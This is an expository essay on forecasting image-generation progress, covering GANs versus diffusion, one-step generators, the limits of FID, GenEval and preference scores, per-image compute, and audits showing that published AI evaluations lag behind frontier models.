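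Gwern was right that researchers left GANs without giving them a fair trial at scale, and the GANs that people later scaled up were competitive. But he underestimated how much work this would take. StyleGAN2 needed a redesign before it could handle varied scenes, and the GANs of 2025 needed a new rule for the learning rate and extra training signals for their early layers, which had contributed almost nothing to the picture. GANs were both beaten and abandoned, in the sense that researchers can leave a method that needs this much care for one that works the first time, even if both could eventually reach the same quality.

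### What else changed

Between 2020 and 2022 image generators also got captioned training data, better ways of processing text, more computing power and a free public release. No experiment has varied these one at a time across model families, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the gain. We can set rough limits if we separate progress on ImageNet from the new ability to generate images from a sentence.

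**Captioned images.** ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs with labels but no captions. Developers of text-to-image systems used web collections such as LAION, with hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images. No model from any family could have learned to generate images from sentences without captions, so all progress on that task depended on them. Captions contributed nothing to the progress on ImageNet, where the data stayed the same.

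**Language encoders.** An encoder such as CLIP turns a sentence into a list of numbers that an image model can take as input. Gwern points out that most GANs were built before CLIP was in general use, and that a GAN could use its output too. The GANs of 2019 therefore lacked text control partly because they came too early. Encoders probably explain much of the improvement in prompt-following, but they are themselves trained on captioned data, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of the data.

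**Computing power.** *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017) compared GAN designs at equal computing budgets and found that differences between the algorithms mattered less as the budget grew. On a limited budget, such as a month of computing time, a bad algorithm might even beat a good one. Hyun and colleagues measured the effect of computing power within their own GAN design and fitted a curve:

FID ≈ 352,000 × C^(−0.456)

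where C is the total training compute in billions of operations. On this curve, ten times the compute cuts FID by 65 percent. Going from BigGAN-deep's 6.95 to guided diffusion's 4.59 would take only about two and a half times as much. The curve describes a design from 2025 and may not fit BigGAN at all, but it does suggest that ordinary growth in computing power could produce a gain as big as the one that made diffusion famous.

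The release of Stable Diffusion's weights explains much of what the public noticed in 2022 and gave researchers a strong diffusion model to build on, but it did not improve the best laboratory model. GAN researchers had less to build on. DeepMind published BigGAN's generator but not its discriminator, so, by Gwern's account, Tensorfork could not continue the training and had to start from scratch.

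The switch from GANs to diffusion can't have been essential for a gain of the size seen on ImageNet in 2021, because a GAN took the record back nine months later. For generating images from text, the best evidence on whether diffusion was essential is how soon other kinds of model did the same job with similar inputs. Two autoregressive models, the first DALL-E and Parti, kept pace with the diffusion systems, and Gwern lists both among the systems that reached new heights of realism. GigaGAN, a GAN, followed DALL-E 2 by eleven months.

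If diffusion had never existed, good text-to-image systems might have arrived at about the same time through autoregressive models, and perhaps a year later through GANs. This is a guess, and it could be off in either direction. GigaGAN's developers had the example of diffusion models to follow, so the true delay would be longer. But few people were working on large GANs after 2021, and more researchers might have shortened it. Even a year's delay would be a modest part of the three or four years between StyleGAN's portraits and Stable Diffusion.

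### Adversarial training comes back

Diffusion models typically still involve some GAN training, in which a network is trained against a discriminator. Most of them now work on a compressed version of the image, and a separate network compresses and rebuilds it. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) notes that developers train that separate network partly with an adversarial loss, which allows small errors in fine detail.

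Discriminators also helped with the main weakness of diffusion models, the many passes needed to make each picture. One remedy is distillation. A finished diffusion model, the teacher, turns random numbers into pictures over many passes, and a student network learns to turn the same numbers into the same pictures in one pass. A discriminator penalises the student when its pictures look fake, so the student is in effect a GAN generator that also learns from a diffusion model.

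*Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs* describes a GAN, trained to imitate a diffusion model, that nearly matched GigaGAN on captioned photographs. Its FID was 9.29 against GigaGAN's 9.09, and its recall was slightly higher (0.64 against 0.60). Training took 43.6 A100-days, about 1 percent of GigaGAN's total. The saving is less impressive than it sounds, because someone had presumably already used a lot of compute to train the diffusion model. Even so, starting from an existing diffusion model was the least compute-intensive known way to get a good text-to-image GAN in 2024.

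### How the one-step generators of 2026 work

Newer methods train a one-step generator from scratch, with neither a teacher nor a discriminator. One group builds on flow matching, which draws a straight path between a real image x and random noise ε:

z = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

Here t runs from 0 (the image) to 1 (the noise), and the velocity along this path is v = ε − x. An ordinary flow model learns the velocity at each point and follows it back from noise to image in small steps. It can't do this in one step because many different images could have produced the same noise, and the first direction it takes is an average over all of them.

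MeanFlow, a method from 2025, has the network learn the average velocity u over a whole stretch of the route, from time r to time t. Once the network knows u for the full route, a single subtraction gives the picture:

image = noise − u(noise, 0, 1)

The difficulty is that nobody can look up the average velocity in the training data. MeanFlow gets round this with an identity that links it to the velocity at a single point:

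v = u + (t − r) · du/dt

During training, the program has both x and ε, so it can calculate ε − x and adjust the network to bring the right-hand side as close as possible to that value, without tracing the whole route. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* extends the method so that the network outputs an image directly in pixels and needs no separate compressor.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, took a different approach with a model called W-Flow. It has no path from noise to image at all. At each training step the generator makes a batch of pictures, and the program works out where each one ought to move:

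target = x + η · (R(x) − G(x))

R(x) is a weighted average of real images. The weights come from a plan that matches the whole batch of generated pictures to a batch of real ones while keeping the total difference between matched pictures small. G(x) is the same kind of average over a second batch of generated pictures, and η sets the size of the move. Adding R(x) pulls the picture towards real images, and subtracting G(x) stops the generated ones from crowding together. When the generated and real collections match, the two terms cancel and the pictures stay put. The generator then learns to produce the target from the same random numbers by minimizing squared error.

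The second batch matters because if the program compares a batch with itself, each picture matches itself perfectly and the correction stops working properly. In a small version of the model, this worsened FID from 7.08 to 17.57.

A GAN's generator gets its directions from a discriminator that is also still learning. W-Flow calculates these directions directly from samples, which avoids training two networks against each other. Han and colleagues report that their model samples about 100 times faster than multi-step diffusion models with similar FID.

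These models cannot yet replace the systems people use. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) compared three one-step models, including MeanFlow, with multi-step systems such as Stable Diffusion 3.5. The one-step models showed visible distortions in faces and fine details despite their good FID. On PickScore, an automatic estimate of which pictures people prefer, the best of them scored 20.15 in one step, against 21.78 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 25 steps. The one-step models were also trained on ImageNet labels and could not take a sentence as input. The comparison did not include W-Flow, so it may be somewhat out of date on quality.

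### Is diffusion being replaced or absorbed?

Autoregressive models have returned to widely used products. OpenAI described the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive, whereas DALL-E 2 had been a diffusion model. Other systems combine methods. MAR, which has one of the best ImageNet scores that Hyun and colleagues collected, builds a picture in parts, as an autoregressive model does, and uses a small diffusion network to fill in each part. Scale-RAE, a flow model in the one-step comparison, processes requests through the language model Qwen2.

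So far, newer image generators seem to be borrowing from diffusion models more than replacing them. The GAN of 2025 works in the compressed image space that diffusion models made standard, and it learns partly from pictures with different amounts of added noise. Its discriminator copies features from a ready-made vision network, a technique Hyun and colleagues took from diffusion research. W-Flow drops the denoising but keeps DiT's type of network and the same compressed space.

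This makes the forecast "diffusion will lose its lead by 2029" hard to resolve. MeanFlow learns from mixtures of image and noise, so most people would count it as a relative of diffusion even though it takes one step. W-Flow is less clearly one. The resolution criteria could define a diffusion or flow model as one whose main training task is to estimate noise or velocity on a path between noise and data, which would include MeanFlow but exclude W-Flow. If the criteria instead required many sampling steps, neither would count, and the forecast could come true several years earlier.

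### What a change of family tells a forecaster

A switch to a new model family is good evidence that researchers found it easier to work with, but weaker evidence that the old family could not have produced the same results. To distinguish these explanations, a forecaster can check how far a rival family got with similar data and computing power. In text-to-image work, the rivals achieved most of the same capability within about a year. If that is typical, the arrival of a promising new family should shift a capability forecast by months, and the lack of one is a poor reason to expect slow progress. But this is only one case, and a field with no strong rivals could behave differently.

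Forecasts about speed and cost deserve a bigger adjustment. StyleGAN-XL and DiT made equally realistic pictures, but StyleGAN-XL made a thousand in about a minute, while DiT took about an hour. A new one-step method could well decide whether AI video runs in real time by a certain date, but it would have much less effect on whether the video follows a complicated script.

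## Choosing what to measure

Progress in image generation over the same few years can look slow or fast depending on the measure. In January 2024, SiT, a flow-matching relative of DiT, scored an FID of 2.06 on ImageNet. In September 2026, *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach* (Xu and Wang, 2026) presented FiST, which uses almost the same network and scores 1.11. FID fell by 46 percent in 32 months, a rate that would halve it every three years. Between the same two models, the computation per image fell from about 59,000 billion operations to 360 billion, halving about every four months.

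### The FID series since 2021

To turn two scores into a rate, divide the months between them by the number of times the score halved:

halving time = months / log₂(first score / last score)

Guided diffusion scored an FID of 4.59 in May 2021, and FiST scored 1.11 in September 2026. FID therefore halved about every 31 months, with 2.05 halvings in 64 months. The table gives the main steps in between, all for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Several models need 500 passes because they take 250 steps and guidance doubles the number of passes at each step.

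| Date | Model | Passes per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Guided diffusion | 250 | 4.59 |
| February 2022 | StyleGAN-XL (a GAN) | 1 | 2.30 |
| December 2022 | DiT | 500 | 2.27 |
| April 2025 | REPA-E (trained together with its image compressor) | 500 | 1.12 |
| April 2026 | A one-step model trained directly on FID | 1 | 0.72 |
| August 2026 | GenFirst (also trained with its compressor) | 500 | 0.97 |
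| September 2026 | FiST | 3 | 1.11 |

FiST is not the record holder, and the halving time changes a good deal with other endpoints:

- Ending at GenFirst, the best model in the table that did not train on FID, gives 28 months.
- Ending at the model that did train on FID gives 22 months.
- Starting at StyleGAN-XL and ending at FiST gives 52 months.

For models that make a picture in a single pass, the halving time varies even more with the starting point. MeanFlow scored 3.43 in May 2025, and Han and colleagues reached 1.29 with W-Flow a year later, a halving time of eight and a half months. But StyleGAN-XL had already scored 2.30 in one pass in February 2022. Measured from there to the same W-Flow result, the halving time is 61 months, so the shorter figure partly reflects a new family of models catching up with an older one.

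FID also fell faster before most people had heard of image generators than it did afterwards. It halved about every 23 months from BigGAN (8.1, September 2018) to StyleGAN-XL (2.30, February 2022), but only about every 43 months from StyleGAN-XL to GenFirst. The second period includes DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and everything since, so anyone judging the pace by FID alone would have concluded that progress slowed just as the public got generators that could make images from a sentence.

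### Why the rate should not be projected

If FID kept halving every 31 months, it would reach about 0.55 in April 2029, but nobody could tell from that number how the pictures would look. The trend line fell below 1.68, the score of real ImageNet photographs, in early 2025. Below that level, a lower score means only that the generated images match the training photographs statistically more closely than a fresh set of real photographs would. A program that copied its training set would score close to zero.

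The second problem is Inception, the recognition network that FID relies on. A 2023 study of GAN evaluation by Yang and colleagues mapped which parts of a portrait most influenced the score. With Inception, these were things like hats, sunglasses and microphones rather than the face. They also showed that this is easy to exploit. They selected pictures from a published StyleGAN face generator so that Inception classified them into the same mix of objects as the real photographs. FID improved by 5.7 percent, from 2.81 to 2.65, although the generator had not changed. With ConvNeXt, a newer recognition network, the same selection made almost no difference to the score.

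In 2026, Yang and colleagues, who trained generators on the Fréchet distance, deliberately took this much further. They optimised a generator for Inception-based scores, using a learning rate 100 times their usual one. It reached an FID of 2.09, which would have beaten both StyleGAN-XL and DiT in 2022, but its pictures had obvious defects and unnatural colours.

*AdvFD* (2026) lists two more weaknesses: the score depends on how many images are used to compute it, and it relies on the Gaussian assumption. The second matters because very different shapes can have the same averages and covariances. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* with a two-turn spiral hidden in 64 dimensions. A small generator trained on the Fréchet distance never traced the spiral, however many samples it got per step, because averages and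 covariances aren't enough to describe one.

Finally, people compute FID in different ways. When Yang and colleagues ran published models through their own pipeline, REPA-E scored 1.17 and RAE scored 1.16. In Xu and Wang's table of reported results, the order is reversed, with REPA-E at 1.12 and RAE at 1.13. Xu and Wang also report FiST's results from the point in training that gave the lowest FID, which is reasonable but makes the model look better.

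FiST also benefited from a pretrained image-recognition network, which guided diffusion did not have in 2021. It starts from a version of SiT that had learned to match that network's features. When Xu and Wang used plain SiT throughout instead, their final training stage brought no improvement and the score stayed above 8. The fall from guided diffusion's 4.59 to FiST's 1.11 therefore partly reflects progress in image recognition, and a forecaster who projects it forward also assumes that recognition networks will keep improving in ways that help generators.

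### Distances over many networks

The obvious repair is to use several recognition networks. Researchers call these networks encoders. Raw distances from different encoders are on different scales, so Yang and colleagues divide each one by the distance that real photographs get:

ratio = distance(generated images, training photographs) / distance(other real photographs, training photographs)

They then average the ratio over six encoders. Real photographs score 1, and a model that scores 2 is, on average, twice as far from the training photographs as real ones are. They trained one generator further against different encoders to see how the new measure relates to FID.

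| Version of the generator | FID | Average ratio over six encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Trained further against Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| Trained further against SigLIP2, which matches images with captions | 7.71 | 5.85 |

Training against SigLIP2 made FID much worse, more than doubling it, but cut the average ratio by more than half. The images were consistent with the ratio, with better-structured objects in the versions trained on newer encoders than in the version with the lowest FID. The paper's best 256-pixel model had a ratio of 1.89, still clearly worse than real photographs. REPA-E, which had scored better than real photographs on FID, had a ratio of 3.04.

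A better encoder alone would not solve the problem. Feng and colleagues trained a generator against DINOv2, a modern encoder that captures much more about what an image shows than Inception does. The ratio for that encoder fell from 1.81 to 1.01, nearly the level of real photographs. The generator's lizards became hard to tell from real ones, but its typewriters still had implausible keyboards.

Feng and colleagues therefore average over 14 encoders. They also replace the Fréchet distance with one that doesn't assume the features are Gaussian. To compute it, they project the features of both sets of images onto 1,024 random directions, sort the values along each direction and compare the two sorted lists. The released models in their comparison score between 2.05 and 5.93, and their own model scores 1.30. But their model trained on ten of the 14 encoders, so its score of 1.54 on the other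 four is the fairer figure.

Feng and colleagues also scored older models, so these four encoders give a short history. Real photographs score 1, so the excess over 1 is the interesting quantity.

| Model | FID | Excess on four encoders |
|---|---|---|
| DiT (December 2022) | 2.27 | 2.39 |
| REPA-E (April 2025) | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Feng and colleagues' model (2026) | Not the aim | 0.54 |

The excess roughly halved in 28 months and then halved again in less than two years. Over that second period, the best FID, excluding models trained on it, fell only from 1.12 to 0.97. Progress nearly stopped by FID but continued, and may have sped up, on the four encoders. Three points are weak evidence of a trend, and a generator can also be optimized to score well on a panel of encoders, though this takes more effort. Yang and colleagues say that their ratio does not replace human judgement.

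### What people can tell apart

If a forecast claims that generated pictures will pass for photographs, the natural test is to show people both. Nightingale and Farid (2022) did this with faces from StyleGAN2 and found that people did no better than chance at telling them from photographs. StyleGAN2 is older than DDPM, so by this measure generated portraits already passed for photographs before diffusion models had begun to compete. Any later progress on portraits doesn't count under this measure, however large the improvement in FID.

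The result also shows that a human test can come long after the achievement it measures. The faces had existed for at least a year and a half when people failed to spot them, so dating the achievement by the study places it too late, and the model's release is a better date.

Portraits are an easy case, since the face fills the picture and always sits in about the same place. In a 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, which used the thousand categories of ImageNet, people still preferred real photographs. The 17 participants cast 2,929 valid votes, each time looking at two grids of nine pictures from the same category and choosing the one that looked more faithful, or calling a tie. A tie counted as half a win for each side, so a generator whose pictures looked as faithful as real photographs would score 50 percent against them, and even the best generator scored lower.

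The grids make this test stricter than one with single pictures. If one generated picture in ten has a visible flaw, a grid of nine has a 61 percent chance of containing at least one, so the same generator could pass a test of single pictures and fail this one. The study is small and covers research models that generate pictures from labels. It is therefore weak evidence about commercial generators, which work from sentences and often touch up the result. Forecasters predicting photorealism have to specify what the pictures show, how many pictures viewers see at once, and whether the viewers are looking for fakes.

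Researchers often use networks that predict human preferences instead of recruiting people, but these networks are less reliable than they sound. *Guidance Matters* (2026) tested several such scores and found that they mostly rise as colours become more saturated, even on real photographs with the saturation turned up. One of them, HPS v2, also rises as guidance gets stronger, regardless of the effect on the picture. Feng and colleagues report that PickScore, another network of this kind, rated their pictures above real photographs in 63.6 percent of ImageNet's categories. That could mean that the pictures are excellent, but a score that rates generated images above photographs is no longer useful for measuring how close the two are.

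### Whether the picture matches the text

Of the measures so far, only the preference scores take the prompt into account, and they mix how well an image follows the prompt with how good it looks. Since 2023, the usual benchmark for prompt-following has been GenEval, and the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image, among many others, reported results on it. Its short prompts ask for one object, two objects, a certain number of objects, a colour, a position, or two objects that each have a different colour. An object detector, a network that finds and labels the things in a picture, then checks whether the image contains everything the prompt asked for.

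This worked well at first. According to *GenEval* (2023), the detector agreed with human annotators on 83 percent of images, while the annotators agreed with each other on 88 percent. On the 860 images where all five annotators gave the same answer, the detector agreed with them 91 percent of the time. An older automatic score based on CLIP agreed with them on 87 percent of those images and did much worse than the detector at counting.

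GenEval has since worn out in two ways. The first is ordinary saturation. Feng and colleagues break down the result for FLUX.2 [klein], a small and fast text-to-image model from 2026:

| Prompt asks for | Share correct |
|---|---|
| One object | 99.4% |
| Two objects | 90.4% |
| A colour | 88.0% |
| A number of objects | 79.1% |
| Two objects, each in its own colour | 62.3% |
| A position | 57.5% |

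The overall score of 79.4 percent obscures the gap between the first category, which is solved, and the last, which is a little over half solved. Only the last row is of much use for a forecast about the position of objects in a picture.

The second way is drift, where the automatic judge becomes less accurate as the images change. GenEval's detector worked well on images from 2023, but its scores for newer models were found to have moved away from human judgement. That finding led to GenEval 2, a harder successor from December 2025. *DynEval* (2026) also lists reliance on a detector among GenEval's main limits.

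*EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for making image models follow prompts better, reports a second check of 227 pictures made with the method, all of which GenEval had failed. The language model GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (84 percent) met the prompt and only 37 were real failures. If that is right, reading the GenEval score as a measure of remaining work would overestimate that work about sixfold. GPT-5.5 may be too lenient, and it checked only the failures, so it could not find pictures that GenEval had wrongly passed. Still, a forecast such as "a model will reach 98 percent on GenEval by 2028" could fail because GenEval's detector makes mistakes, even if models had become that accurate long before.

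A benchmark can also become less informative when developers train towards it. Feng and colleagues turned FLUX.2 [klein] from a four-step model into a one-step model, and its GenEval score rose from 79.4 to 82.6 percent, although its counting score fell from 79.1 to 75.6 percent. They trained it on about 300,000 pictures from the four-step version, selected partly with PickScore and partly with a check similar to GenEval's. Some of the overall gain probably reflects that selection.

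GenEval 2 deals with the known faults for now, but small score differences on it mean little. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates how much the score varies with the random seed alone. With one picture per prompt, the standard error is about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2 [klein]. Averaging four pictures per prompt halves both. Even then, a gap of less than about 3 points between two models as noisy as FLUX.2 [klein] could easily be due to chance.

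GenEval 2 appeared about 26 months after GenEval, and *GenOlympiad* (2026), which tests the limits of the strongest image models, followed less than a year later. At that pace, a prompt benchmark will probably be replaced before a five-year forecast tied to it can be judged. A forecaster can avoid this by writing down the prompts and having people judge the pictures, as one public bet did with five prompts.

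Results on short prompts are also a poor guide to results on long ones. Suppose a model meets each requirement in a prompt 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It then gets everything right on 90 percent of prompts with two requirements, 60 percent of prompts with ten, and 21 percent of prompts with thirty. These figures are rough, because mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, but they show how a model can score nearly perfectly on a benchmark of short prompts and still fail on most paragraph-length ones. A small gain per requirement can also look like a sudden jump on long prompts. If the model met each requirement 99 percent of the time instead of 95, its success rate on prompts with thirty requirements would rise from 21 to 74 percent.

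### What an image costs

The compute needed to generate an image has changed faster than any of the quality measures, at least among diffusion and flow models. FiST needs three passes of about 120 billion operations each, while SiT with guidance needs 500 passes of nearly the same size, or 165 times as much compute in total. Neither figure includes the final step that turns the compressed image back into pixels, which becomes a larger share of the total as the other steps take less compute.

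A trend in the compute needed to generate images only makes sense at a fixed quality, and the level chosen changes the answer. StyleGAN-XL reached an FID of 2.3 in a single pass in February 2022, so the number of passes needed for that quality has not fallen since. But REPA-E reached an FID below 1.2 with 500 passes in April 2025, and *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached 1.155 with one. A smaller model using the same method scores 1.22 with 115 million parameters, about a sixth as many as DiT.

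FID has its usual faults here too, so a forecast about the cost of *usable* pictures needs a quality threshold based on human judgment.

The computation needed for training has fallen as well, but it is harder to count. Li and colleagues build on a method called Priming, which first teaches a network to repair heavily corrupted photographs and then to generate images from pure noise. Priming reached an FID of 1.19 with about a tenth of the computation of earlier one-step generators. Li and colleagues also have the network match the features of DINOv2 during the first stage. Running DINOv2 adds between 4 and 29 percent to the total training computation for the smaller model. They include this in their comparisons but don't appear to count the computation used to train DINOv2.

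Feng and colleagues converted FLUX.2 [klein] to one-step generation in about 90 hours on an H200 graphics processor. That is the right figure for forecasting what a small team can do with models that others have released, but it leaves out almost all the work of building an image generator from scratch.

The price a company charges for a picture depends on its hardware, its margins and how badly it wants customers, as well as on the computation required. A forecast about price should therefore be judged against a published price list for pictures of a stated size and quality.

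### Matching the measure to the forecast

A measure is a poor fit for a forecast if it is easy to imagine the forecast coming true while the score hardly moves, or the score improving a lot while the forecast remains false. By this test, GenEval is a poor fit for most forecasts about long descriptions.

The past pace and the forecast have to use the same measure. Even if the cost of an image halves every few months, that doesn't show that a forecast about video that follows instructions is too slow. Where no single measure fits, using two that can disagree is safer than using one, because a disagreement is often the first sign that one of them no longer tracks progress.

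| Kind of forecast | Fitting measure | Sign that the measure has saturated |
|---|---|---|
| A new method will beat the old one on a standard dataset | FID from one pipeline for both, with a ratio over several encoders as a check | Models score below held-out real photographs, which get 1.68 on ImageNet |
| Generated pictures will pass for photographs | Human detection or side-by-side votes, on a stated subject | People do no better than chance, or vote for each side half the time |
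| A model will obey short prompts | GenEval 2 by category, with people checking a sample of the verdicts | Leading models differ by less than seed noise, or most "failures" turn out to be the judge's mistakes |
| A model will obey a whole paragraph | Share of prompts with every requirement met, as judged by people | Nearly every prompt succeeds, and the rest are ambiguous |
| People will prefer one generator to another | Direct votes by the intended users | For automatic substitutes: the score rises with colour saturation, or puts generated pictures above photographs |
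| Pictures will become cheap or instant | Computation, seconds or list price per image at a fixed quality | For the number of passes: one pass is the minimum, so later savings show up only in computation or time |
| A small team will be able to train a good model | Total training computation, with a stated rule for borrowed models | The borrowed models account for nearly all of the cost |

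## Getting the starting point right

After choosing a measure, a forecaster needs to find its current value. Someone who mistakes an 18-month-old score for today's will predict every milestone 18 months too late, even with exactly the right rate of progress. That error is almost a third of the period covered by a five-year forecast, and an event predicted for a year from now may already have happened.

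When a forecast gets the starting point wrong, it is usually because it judges current AI by a system that newer ones have surpassed. "Image generators can't draw hands" was a fair description of the systems of 2022, but people kept repeating it long after the leading systems had improved.

### Anchoring

An old figure can distort a forecast even when the forecaster knows it is old. Tversky and Kahneman described why in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the percentage itself. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* quotes a median estimate of 25 among people who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65.

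The wheel had nothing to do with the question, yet a difference of 55 points on it moved the estimates by 20. This is an example of anchoring, in which people start from a number and usually adjust too little. According to *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, the starting number can also be a person's own partial calculation. A forecaster who takes the date they worked out last year and adjusts it for the latest news is starting from such a number. Knowing the field may not help much, since *Anchoring Revisited* describes the effect as independent of people's motivation or expertise.

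A benchmark score contains real information, and a forecast should depend on it. But if the score is old and scores have been rising, the forecaster starts too low and then allows too little for progress in the months since. Both errors make the forecast too low. It is safer to look up a new score and redo the calculation than to adjust the old forecast.

### How old results get into new forecasts

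Some of the delay comes from publishing. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, mentions a paper that came out three days after acceptance, which is very fast for a journal, but the newest model tested was already about 287 days old.

Researchers also often test a cheaper model than the best one on sale. AI companies sell several sizes of model from the same generation, and release dates don't reveal the difference. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, came out on the same day, but Opus was clearly more capable.

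A capable model can score badly when it is prompted poorly. In 2021, the developers of an ethics model called Delphi reported that it scored 91 percent on their test, while the language model GPT-3 scored 52 percent, about what guessing would give. GPT-3 had been given the questions in an unfamiliar format, without examples. With better prompts and a few worked examples, it scored roughly 84 percent. A forecast that started from 52 percent would have badly underestimated general-purpose models.

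Finally, a claim such as "language models score 68 percent" starts to go out of date at once, but it will stay true if it names the model and the date, as in "GPT-4o scored 68 percent on a test in September 2024."

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an invented example that combines all of these problems. Researchers run a clinical study of GPT-4o mini, a small model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. They write in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A forecaster who starts from the headline then has the wrong model, settings and year, even though nobody has lied.

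### Bowman on underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that language researchers habitually understated what the best systems could do. His main example was a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang, who altered the passages in a reading test called SQuAD in ways that fooled the software but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the normal test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on that version, which cut the error by half. Yet Bowman found widely cited papers from 2020 that used the 2017 result as evidence about current systems.

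He also randomly sampled ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years, compared with two years at another conference later that year.

Bowman accepted that careful analysis takes time, and that researchers have reasons to stick with a model whose behaviour others have already documented. But testing an older model could greatly understate what newer ones can do. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have used with almost the same code, got 96 percent. Anyone reviewing the literature would also find the successes of the newest systems alongside the weaknesses of older ones, and might conclude that the successes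 weren't real.

Some tests give a misleading starting point even when they are recent, because researchers built them entirely from questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero by construction, and similar models do badly too. Bowman calls absolute scores on such tests meaningless as measures of capability.

Bowman thought that much of the underclaiming was an overreaction to hype, and that it would leave people unprepared for more capable systems. One commenter on a draft agreed about the examples but not the motive, because academics also underclaim in plenty of fields where there is no hype to fight. A new method looks better if the old one looks bad, and survey authors copy each other's summaries without checking whether they still hold. At least two of Bowman's examples fit this explanation, because each paper cited earlier work to describe a flaw and then offered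 a fix. Bowman replied that his framing was a little too charitable to some authors.

Knowing the motive can help a forecaster find stale comparisons. If the reply is right, the least reliable figures for existing systems are in papers that propose a replacement. Figures from people who were trying to get the best out of the existing system are safer, though they may be overstated.

Bowman also points out in a footnote that developers try to make each new model repeat the successes of the last one, but nobody tries to preserve the failures. Old successes are therefore usually a safe minimum for what systems can do now, while old failures are much weaker evidence of what they can't do.

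### How far behind the published tests are

Three audits from 2026 estimate the delay. All three cover language models, so their figures don't apply directly to image or video generators, but the publishing habits are probably similar.

**Distance in capability.** Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large research index for papers dated January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They used a DeepSeek language model to sort the papers and record what each had tested.

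To measure how far behind a paper was, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per language model:

gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper

Only about 17 percent of papers tested the best model available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points.

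The median gap of 10.45 depends heavily on assumed test dates. Fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text stated when the tests took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. With an assumed delay of a year, the median gap falls to 3.83, because the models in the papers are then compared with older and weaker ones. With no delay, it rises to 14.84. In the 746 usable papers that stated a date, the median was 3.52.

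The 3.52 is the better estimate of how far behind researchers were when they ran their tests, but it may not be typical. Medical papers were far more likely than coding papers to give a date, and authors who record dates may also choose models more carefully. The 14.84 comes closest to the gap that matters to somebody reading a paper on the day it comes out. A forecaster shouldn't use 10.45 for both purposes.

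Many papers also identify the model only as "ChatGPT", without giving a version. Gringras and Salahshoor treated that as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. When they chose a version by date instead, the median gap fell only to 9.01, so their assumption doesn't explain most of the gap.

They also looked at papers that had tested a model when a stronger one from the same family and period was already available. There were 4,014 of these, and the median difference was 12.63 points. This median is very sensitive to the recorded release dates. More than half of the cases compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose recorded dates are exactly 90 days apart, the limit for counting two models as contemporaries. Correcting GPT-4's date by one day removes those pairs and lowers the median to 8.54.

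An estimated 52.5 percent of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2 percent stated in the abstract whether it was on, and only 21 percent did so even in the full text.

The same data offer a weak check on the dispute about motives. If researchers chose old models to deflate hype, papers with negative conclusions should lag further behind. Gringras and Salahshoor expected this, but the estimated difference was −0.29 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.79 to 0.20. This is some evidence against a campaign to make AI look bad, although Bowman was writing more about how people cite old results than about which models they test.

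Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies. They warn that testing a model behind the frontier does not in itself make a study's findings wrong. A newer model might have failed in the same way.

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 records dated from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, the main index of medical research. For each record that named a model whose release could be dated, they counted the quarters between the newest named model's release and the study's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

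Some of that rise would have happened whatever researchers did. Once a company stops updating a family of models, studies of it fall another quarter behind every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters, or nearly three years, if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023 while each family aged as it really did.

They then compared how fast the actual lag and the counterfactual lag grew per quarter:

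share of the drift avoided = 1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56%

So medical researchers were moving to newer models, but at only a little over half the rate needed to keep the lag steady. Without the counterfactual, they could easily seem to have stayed with the models of 2023.

The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, while the median preprint tested one released three months earlier. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of model, not to the time that trials take. Among studies of model families still receiving updates, trials lagged no more than other designs. But that comparison includes only 22 trials and doesn't really separate the two explanations. A trial that started with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and was published in 2025 counts as a study of a discontinued family, partly because it took two years.

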